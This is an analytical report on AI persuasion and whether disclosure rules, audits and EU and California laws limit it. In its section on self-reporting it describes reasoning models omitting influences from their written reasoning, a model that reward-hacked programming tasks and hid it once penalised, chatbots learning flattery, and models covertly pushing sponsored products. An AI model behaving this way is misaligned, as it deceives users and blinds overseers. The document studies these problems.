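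Testing some other technique can mislead in the opposite direction. A researcher who studied only repetition would find a retained share of 1 and conclude that the notice was useless, even though the campaign had lost 3 points because of it.

The protection also tends to shrink as the influencer searches more widely. Suppose techniques' undisclosed effects are spread evenly between 0 and 12 points, the shares they retain after a notice are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two are unrelated. A notice then removes half of the average technique's effect. But an influencer that can choose among 10 such techniques typically loses about 30% of its influence, and one that can choose among 1,000 loses about 4%, because it can usually find a technique that is both strong and almost unaffected by the notice.

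That result depends heavily on the assumption that strength and retained share are unrelated. If the strongest techniques are strong because people don't know about them, disclosure will weaken them most and a wide search will help much less. Finding the best technique also takes a lot of data. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, the campaign needs about 25,000 people per technique to reliably distinguish an effect of 8.5 points from one of 9. A large platform has that many users, though, and a smaller campaign that picked the story by mistake would lose only half a point.

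In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, a full disclosure card roughly halved a chatbot's effect. The chatbot used the instructions that had been most persuasive in earlier work by Hackenburg and colleagues, and nobody had adjusted them to suit the card. A campaign that had to show the card could test hundreds of other sets of instructions with it. The campaign might find none that worked better, but an experiment with one set of instructions can't establish that none exists.

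### What survives the search

Whether this adaptation is bad depends on which techniques still work after disclosure. If people discount tricks but not good reasons once they know what the influencer wants, a disclosure rule pushes influencers to use good reasons instead of tricks. The campaign in the example would have to stop pretending to be neutral and find better arguments, and its 9 points of influence would not be objectionable.

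Techniques can also survive disclosure because they never depended on secrecy or on good reasons. Defaults are one example, since people may keep them out of inertia or attachment. Anchors seem to be another. In an experiment that Cain describes in his dissertation, 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States, after seeing a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some read that the figure came from someone trying to get an artificially high or low answer. Students' answers still shifted towards the figures, and the warnings had no significant effect. The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, but there is no sign that disclosing intent removed the influence.

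The shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues is a useful test of the filter idea because they picked the sponsored books at random. A chatbot that gave only good reasons, and gave them evenly, would have had no grounds to favour these books. Yet the persuasive chatbot kept most of its effect even with a warning and labels, so the effect that remained did not come mainly from the books' merit.

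A regulator could use the same method on other systems by having a company's chatbot promote good and bad products with the notice in place, then comparing how well each sells. If the chatbot sells both equally well, disclosure isn't filtering out bad reasons.

#### Persuasion by volume

Factual claims are harder to classify because they look like reasons whether or not they are good reasons. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models in conversations with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training the models to persuade increased their effect by up to 51%, and changing their instructions increased it by up to 27%. These gains came largely from packing the conversation with information. But the changes that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

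Optimizing a chatbot for persuasiveness alone could therefore produce one that makes many claims, some of them false. A reader who knows that the chatbot is meant to change her mind still has to work out which claims to doubt. Checking 25 claims at three minutes each would take her an hour and a quarter, so she will probably believe most of them or dismiss most of them without judging them on their merits.

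Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment suggested that disclosure can make people more sceptical of a chatbot like this, but of its true claims as well as its false ones. A rule that penalised false claims would deal with the inaccuracy more directly, but the chatbot could still select true claims that favour one side. That selection would have less effect on readers who understood perfectly how the chatbot made it, but people reading 25 claims in a hurry don't have that understanding.

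### The notice as part of the pitch

So far the notice has been fixed and only the message has changed. An influencer that also writes the notice can choose the notice and message that work best together. For example, a campaign might instruct a chatbot to change people's opinions about a new bypass. Its notice could say "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion" or "We set up this chatbot to share the case for the bypass, so that you can make up your own mind." Both may be true, but the second is likely to put fewer people on their guard. If the campaign tests 50 versions and keeps whichever loses the least support, it will tend to settle on wording that reassures people.

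*Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) found that a blogger's disclosed conflict of interest could increase readers' trust in the blogger's expertise, which made the blogger more persuasive. The effect was weaker when readers thought carefully about the disclosure. An influencer that wanted this benefit would therefore have a reason to show the disclosure when people were too busy to think carefully about it.

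Loewenstein, Cain and Sah report that people were less likely to follow bad advice when they had a cooling-off period before deciding. A seller could comply with a disclosure rule but leave customers little time to think, by revealing its commission just before a discount expires. It could also disclose the commission after customers have spent half an hour filling in forms and don't want to start again.

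Extra detail can also help the influencer, because people are less likely to read a long notice. Vague notices can be just as uninformative. Cain quotes one from the stockbroker Charles Schwab, which warned that the firm or its employees, directors or consultants "may have" interests in the securities it discussed. The warning covers almost every possible conflict but doesn't help a customer decide whether to doubt a particular recommendation.

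#### Explanations that persuade

Mechanism disclosure gives an optimizer even more choice over what to disclose, because there are usually many ways to explain how a system works. In *Algorithmic Transparency and Manipulation* (2023), Klenk argues that explaining an algorithm's output can itself be manipulative. He applies his view that manipulators don't care whether their influence reveals reasons to people. A bank that has refused someone a loan might choose whichever of several true explanations produces the fewest complaints, whether or not it helps the applicant understand the decision.

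Explanations can also make false claims more convincing. In a 2025 study, Danry and colleagues asked 1,192 people to judge news headlines with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong on purpose. Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did, and they increased belief in false headlines more than labelling those headlines as true did. People found the explanations less credible when the logic was faulty, so a deceiver that chose its explanations by testing them would presumably learn to avoid obvious gaps in its reasoning.

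A ban on false explanations would cover Danry and colleagues' deceptive AI but not the bank. A regulator could stop influencers from choosing the most reassuring true statement by writing the notice itself and fixing when it appears. Influencers would then have much less freedom, but they could still adapt what comes after the notice. For example, a chatbot might play it down by saying, "They make us show everyone that! Anyway, how can I help?"

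### Small steps past an endorsement test

An optimizer could also find ways to pass an endorsement test. Martin's taste in television changed so gradually that he might have accepted each month's change, even though he would have refused the whole change at the start. His streaming service never asked for his permission, but a company that discloses everything and asks at every step could get much the same result.

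Imagine a meal-planning app that earns a commission on takeaways. Leila orders one a week. The app offers to add another, explains that it earns a commission, and waits for her to agree. A month later it makes the same offer. By June she is ordering six a week, and she has agreed to every increase knowing why the app suggested it.

Suppose customers have a 10% chance of accepting five extra takeaways at once, but a 90% chance of accepting each one when asked separately, provided they accepted those before it. A single request for five produces an average of 0.5 extra takeaways per customer. Asking for one at a time, up to five, and stopping at the first refusal produces 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66 + 0.59, or about 3.7. If the company's software tries requests of different sizes and keeps those that lead to the most orders, it will end up making small ones without anyone planning it.

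Asking for a little more each time isn't always objectionable. Running coaches do this too, and a beginner who would refuse to train for a marathon may be delighted to end up running one. The difference is that the coach's final aim is usually clear from the start, so the runner can decide whether she shares it.

The test would work better if it covered the whole series of requests. At the fourth request, the app could be required to tell Leila that she has gone from one takeaway a week to four and that it will probably keep suggesting more, so that she could judge the trend. But her standards may have shifted with her habits, so her approval would be weaker evidence than it seems. A limit she set at the beginning, such as two takeaways a week, would protect her from this, provided the app couldn't persuade her to raise it in small steps.

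### Can a system report its own influence?

Even honest influencers are often unaware of what they are doing, although most disclosure rules assume otherwise. Cain and Banker stress that conflicts of interest usually bias professionals without their noticing. A doctor who asks himself what is best for the patient may sincerely choose the drug that also pays him best. He can disclose his payments from the manufacturer, but he can't say how far they have affected his judgement.

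Language models have a similar problem. Many now write out their reasoning before answering, but that reasoning can be fluent and still leave out something that influenced the answer. Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions, sometimes with a hint about the answer, and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's about 39%. Newer models may do better.

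A persuasive chatbot might report that it recommended a product for its battery life when training had taught it to favour products with high commissions. This needn't be a lie in the ordinary sense, because training can reward a habit without giving the chatbot a description of the habit that it could pass on to a customer.

Training can also make the reports worse. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and often wrote in its reasoning that it would do so. When they penalised the model for writing this, it often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. The same could happen if a company let a chatbot write its own disclosures and trained it to increase sales, because candid disclosures would lose sales and training would gradually remove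 them.

The company can, however, measure the size of the effect by experiment. An outside researcher could repeat the experiment without relying on anything the chatbot reported about itself. For a system that learned its techniques by trial and error, this measurement may be the most reliable thing the company can disclose.

### What the rule does rule out

A disclosure rule stops any technique that needs secrecy from working, provided that the disclosure is true and people take it in, so an optimizer can adapt only by using techniques that work in the open. A campaign can't gain influence by posing as a neutral adviser if everyone knows whom it works for. A drug company can't pass off a patients' group's praise for its product as independent if the group has to name the company as its sponsor and readers notice. In the example with three techniques, the campaign lost a quarter of its influence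 under the rule, and it would have lost more without a good alternative to pretending.

The rule can also deter false statements of purpose, but only where someone can check them. Payments from a sponsor leave records, as do the instructions a company gives its chatbot and the measure of success it uses in training. If a company trains a chatbot to maximise sales but tells customers that it is only there to answer questions, those records will show that the statement is false.

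They are less helpful when the company's statement is true and the system has learned something that nobody intended. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to get high satisfaction ratings, and the chatbot learns that customers give higher ratings when it flatters them. The company can truthfully say that it trained the chatbot to satisfy customers, and an auditor who reads the training instructions will find nothing about flattery.

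## What disclosure laws and developers' rules require

The European Union's AI Act lets officials order a company to give them access to a chatbot that may have learned to flatter people, and to explain how it works. The Act entitles customers who talk to the chatbot to learn little more than that it is an AI.

### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. A company that provides a chatbot must design it so that people learn by the start of their first conversation that they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The article also covers some related cases. For example, a shop that uses AI to read customers' emotions from their voices must tell them it is doing so.

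The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July but did not change the duty to identify chatbots. It revised the arrangements for codes of practice on labelling and gave companies until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to the output of generative systems already on the market. The European Commission approved the content of its guidance on Article 50, *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), less than two weeks before the duties began. According to the covering note, the guidelines apply only once the Commission has formally adopted them in all languages.

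Because of the exception for obvious cases, the duty applies only when people might not realise they are talking to a machine. A label then corrects a false belief, which is important to someone who thinks she has made a friend, but in the experiments such labels did not change how much people were persuaded. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that Article 50 doesn't prescribe a particular interface, so a company has some freedom to choose a notice that suits it.

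A company can't use the notice as a defence if it breaks other rules. Recital 137, one of the introductory notes that guide courts in interpreting the Act, says that meeting the transparency duties doesn't make a system or its output lawful.

A law California passed in 2018 prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about a message's content and so sell them something or influence their vote. But anyone who clearly discloses that the bot is a bot isn't liable under that law, however much the bot then pressures people. A second California law, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots. Operators must identify the chatbot as artificial if a reasonable person might take it for a human. If they know a user is a child, they must also remind that user at least every three hours that the chatbot is artificial. People injured by a violation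 can sue, so enforcement doesn't depend entirely on officials.

### Manipulation that people can see

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", if the technique meets three conditions. It must aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. And it must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

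Only the subliminal techniques have to escape people's awareness. Recital 29 explicitly includes techniques that people know about but "are not able to control or resist". Suppose a betting company's chatbot truthfully tells a customer that it has detected he is trying to quit and will keep offering him free bets until he plays. He fully understands this, plays, and loses his savings. On the hidden-influence account, nobody has manipulated him. The ban could still apply, because it depends on whether the chatbot impaired his ability to decide and harmed him.

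Disclosure can still affect the outcome of a case. If a notice left the customer able to make an informed decision, the ban would not apply, because one of its conditions would not be met. The California bot law, by contrast, protects a company for giving notice, whether or not the notice has that effect.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned practices give somewhat more support to the hidden-influence account. They describe manipulation as covert in most cases and contrast it with persuasion that is transparent and respects people's autonomy, so secrecy is a common sign of manipulation but not a requirement. The guidelines also recognise that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from people's feedback without anyone intending it. This helps cover optimizers, which Susser and colleagues' definition may miss because it requires an intention to hide the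 influence.

The harm condition severely limits the ban. A chatbot that steers someone towards a sponsored novel costing a few dollars hardly does that person significant harm, even if it steers millions of others the same way. Under Recital 29, ordinary, lawful advertising practices are also not in themselves harmful manipulation. Most of the influences in the experiments on defaults and shopping would therefore be legal under Article 5(1)(a), with or without a notice.

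### Advertisements, feeds and page design

EU rules on political advertising require much more disclosure than Article 50 does. Regulation (EU) 2024/900, which has applied in full since October 2025, makes publishers label each political advertisement, name its sponsor and anyone who controls the sponsor, and provide a fuller notice with details such as the amount spent. If an online advertisement is targeted using personal data, viewers must also be able to learn the main criteria and logic behind the targeting. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that the regulation does not govern AI chatbots, but they think its approach would suit chatbots better than an identity label.

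The regulation restricts targeting as well as requiring disclosure. Advertisers may target people online only with data that those people provided, and only with their explicit consent to its use for political advertising. They may not build profiles from sensitive data such as religion or health, even with consent. In response, Google and Meta stopped selling political advertising in the EU. This is a drawback, because small parties lost two obvious places to buy openly labelled advertisements, while unpaid posts and chatbots remained available.

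The Digital Services Act covers online platforms such as social networks and marketplaces. Users must be able to see that an advertisement is an advertisement, who paid for it, and the main criteria for showing it to them. Platforms must also state the main criteria their recommender systems use in their terms and conditions. The largest platforms have to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, keep a public archive of advertisements, pay for a yearly independent audit, and explain the design and testing of their algorithms to regulators who ask. The rules probably wouldn't cover Martin's streaming service, since they apply to platforms that distribute their users' material.

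In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the Act. It found that X's blue ticks deceived users about who had been verified, that its advertising archive was inadequate, and that it had obstructed researchers' access to public data. The last two breaches concerned information that outsiders needed in order to check on the platform.

Article 25 of the same Act bans platforms from designing pages that deceive or manipulate users, and it makes no exception for disclosed designs. It leaves out practices that consumer or data protection law already covers, and it doesn't apply to an ordinary online shop.

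### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Commission proposed a law on 11 November 2026 that would close this gap. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal would ban deceptive or manipulative page design by any trader with an online interface. It would also add a list of designs that are always unfair, and the Commission could extend that list without a new law. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* reports that pre-ticked boxes would be among the banned practices. The European Parliament and the Council must still agree on a text, and the rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force.

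William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) describes another clause, under which customers could let an AI agent buy things for them without asking each time. But if the agent's provider receives a payment for proposing a purchase, or has any other conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and get the customer's confirmation.

The law firm William Fry calls the clause a duty of loyalty. That seems generous, because an agent could still recommend whatever paid best instead of what suited the customer best, as long as it disclosed the payment and waited for the customer to agree. Leila's meal-planning app already did both before each extra takeaway, and she still went from one a week to six.

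The clause may do more good by changing companies' incentives. An agent that earns a commission would have to interrupt the customer every time it buys groceries, while an agent that earns none could buy them unsupervised. Some companies might give up commissions to avoid the interruptions, much as advisers in Sah and Loewenstein's experiment refused a conflict of interest they would have had to disclose.

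Critics have objected most strongly to the proposal's rules on addictive features, such as videos that play one after another. According to Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026), adults would get the right to switch these features off. Kathleen Van Brempt, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, complains that a hidden "off" switch puts all the responsibility on the user. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, makes a similar objection to the proposal as a whole. Van Brempt's group wants the features to stay off until a user explicitly turns them on. The dispute is over the default setting, and the experiments on disclosed defaults suggest that this choice matters a great deal even if every user knows about the switch.

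The table sets out how the main laws treat disclosure.

| Rule | What must come out | Who learns it | Who can check | Does disclosure excuse the influence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50(1) | The system is an AI | The user | The EU's AI Office or national authorities | No |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Nothing, since it bans the practice | Nobody | The same authorities | No, but it may show that the person could still decide |
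| Political advertising regulation | Sponsor, spending and targeting logic | The viewer and the public | National authorities, with data for researchers and journalists | It makes the advertisement lawful, but not banned targeting |
| Digital Services Act, advertisements and feeds | Who paid, and the main criteria | The user, and outsiders for the largest platforms | Regulators, auditors and approved researchers | Not if the design is deceptive |
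| California's 2018 bot law | The bot is a bot | The person it contacts | Public prosecutors | Yes, under that law |
| Digital Fairness Act, AI agents (proposed) | Payments and conflicts of interest | The customer | Consumer authorities and courts | Largely, if the customer confirms |

### What developers tell their models

AI companies also write rules for their own models. In January 2026, Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should think and behave. It forbids Claude to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency. Its rule of thumb is that if Claude is influencing someone "in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing", something has probably gone wrong.

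This is a version of Thaler and Sunstein's publicity principle in which the influencer is the judge. An endorsement test that asked the target could give a different answer. Suppose an insurer's chatbot tells a customer, "I'm going to keep asking you to renew, because about a third of people give in by the fifth time." The chatbot is evidently comfortable disclosing its method, but the customer may well detest it. Alice's friends weren't comfortable telling her about her surprise party, but she would have been delighted by it.

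In that sentence, Anthropic treats discomfort as a warning but doesn't say that comfort is enough. This is sensible, because failing the test is more informative than passing it. But the result depends on what the model is comfortable with (whatever comfort is in a language model), and training it to increase sales could change that, much as the streaming service changed what Martin approved of.

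OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, prohibits the assistant from trying to "steer the user in pursuit of an agenda of its own", and counts psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as ways of steering. It also forbids helping anyone to manipulate the political views of particular people or groups, but allows political persuasion aimed at a general audience. These rules don't rely on a thought experiment about what the assistant would happily disclose or what the user would accept. However, the ban on steering covers only an agenda of the assistant's "own", and a shop's chatbot usually pursues the shop's agenda, so other parts of the document have to cover many cases.

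Both documents are public, but outsiders can check only whether a model behaves as the documents describe. Salvi and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 were among the models that followed instructions to push sponsored books, sometimes covertly. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 before it published the constitution. Newer models may refuse such instructions more often, but a written rule doesn't prove that they do.

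### Disclosure to an auditor

A customer who reads a disclosure notice learns about the influence while she can still resist it, but she sees only one conversation, spends a few seconds on the notice and can't tell whether it is true. An auditor with the same facts can spend weeks comparing a company's instructions with thousands of conversations, but usually arrives after the customer has bought something.

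Suppose a commission makes a chatbot recommend a certain kettle in 55% of conversations instead of 50%. No customer could detect this small bias from her own conversation, but an auditor who could switch the commission on and off would have an 80% chance of detecting it by comparing about 1,600 conversations with the commission to about 1,600 without it.

An optimizer also has less opportunity to learn how to win over an auditor. A company can test its notices on thousands of customers, but it can't run thousands of trials on the same official. (It could still train its staff, or a model, to recognise an audit and behave well during it.)

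Salvi and colleagues note that auditing is difficult without a system's objectives, constraints and logs. The Omnibus makes some of this information easier to obtain. The EU's AI Office can now order companies to provide access and explanations and to keep documents, and it can appoint independent auditors. These powers cover chatbots built on their provider's own model and AI systems within the largest platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems, such as a chatbot that a small shop builds on another company's model. But the AI Office can use these powers only to enforce the AI Act. The Act doesn't require a chatbot to disclose that it is selling something, so the auditors have no such disclosure to check.

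The main objection to relying on auditors is that the public has to trust them. Under the Digital Services Act, large platforms pay for their own audits, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. The AI Office can choose its own auditors, but it has a limited budget and far more systems to check than auditors to check them. Companies will also object that their training methods are trade secrets. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would let courts and authorities order evidence about how an online practice works, while protecting such secrets.

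### Rules that would bind an optimizer more tightly

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want statements of intent, like the card that halved persuasion in their experiment, to be binding and auditable. Under the Omnibus, a company under investigation can offer commitments that the AI Office then makes legally binding. If the company breaks them, the Office can reopen the case and impose a fine. A similar rule could cover a campaign's declaration of what its chatbot is for.

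Companies would respond to a disclosure rule with statements too vague to be false, such as "This assistant helps you find products you'll love." A better rule would make them disclose what they measure, with a statement such as "We adjust this assistant to increase the amount you spend." An auditor could check that statement against the training and testing records. The rule would also burden honest persuaders, such as a health service whose chatbot encourages vaccination. And the records still wouldn't reveal behavior that a chatbot had learned by accident.

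#### Testing the notice

A regulator could instead require companies to show that a notice changes what people do. Large companies already run randomised experiments on their customers, so they could easily add one version with the notice and another with no influence. A small shop might not have enough buyers for such an experiment. The experiment would also have to expose some customers to the influence without the notice, for comparison.

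A company could easily cheat if the rule set a limit on the retained share. For example, 10 customers in 100 might buy a warranty with no sales pitch, 30 with an undisclosed pitch and 25 with a disclosed one. The undisclosed pitch adds 20 buyers and the disclosed one adds 15, so the retained share is 15/20, or 0.75. If the legal limit is 0.5, the company can write a much pushier undisclosed pitch that sells to 40 customers. The retained share is then 15/30, or 0.5, and the company passes without changing anything its ordinary customers see.

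A limit on the disclosed effect itself, here 15 extra buyers in 100, would prevent this trick. The limit would also have to apply to the company's current pitch, so a chatbot that changed every week would need continual testing. A more serious objection is that a large effect can be innocent. If the warranty is excellent value, selling it to 15 more people benefits them, and a limit would penalise the company for explaining it well. Regulators could apply the limit only to products whose quality doesn't justify the extra sales, but they would then have to judge quality.

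#### Slowing the decision down

Waiting periods and active choices give people a chance to decide again without the pressure. EU consumers can already cancel most online purchases within 14 days, and the Digital Fairness Act would require a reminder and express agreement before a free trial became a paid contract. These rules don't depend on anyone understanding the influence, and they suit people like the recovering alcoholic, who may already understand it.

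Waiting periods and confirmation steps delay the many customers who were sure from the start, and people who have to confirm everything soon confirm without reading. An optimizer could also use the waiting period to send more messages unless the law prohibited it. Most importantly, a waiting period only works if there is a decision to postpone. A law can delay a purchase by two weeks, but there is no transaction to delay when a chatbot changes someone's opinion of a bypass or, over twenty months, their taste in television.

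#### Banning the technique or the motive

A ban applies regardless of what the company discloses, so a company can't avoid it by using a technique that works even when disclosed. The DSA Observatory, a research group that studies the Digital Services Act, wants the Digital Fairness Act to ban design that subjects users to a company's commercial interests at the expense of their autonomy.

Broad wording like this would cover techniques not yet invented, but companies would struggle to know what it allowed, and courts might take years to clarify it. A list of banned designs is clearer but creates an incentive to optimize for designs it omits. The Commission's proposal combines the two and would let the Commission itself add designs to the list. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a dispute over that power, because the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature.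 The objection to bans is stronger in politics, because a government with the power to prohibit persuasive techniques could use it against its opponents.

Another option is to ban the payments that make the influence profitable. Since the end of 2012, Britain has banned financial advisers from taking commission on the investments they recommend to ordinary savers. A similar rule for shopping assistants would remove the incentive to favour the products that pay the highest commission, while leaving the software free to find better ways to help people choose. It would not address influence by a shop's own assistant, since the shop profits from every sale, or by a campaign seeking votes. Critics of the British ban argue that people with modest savings now go without advice because they can't afford the fees. Similarly, a shopping assistant that lost its commissions might start charging a subscription.
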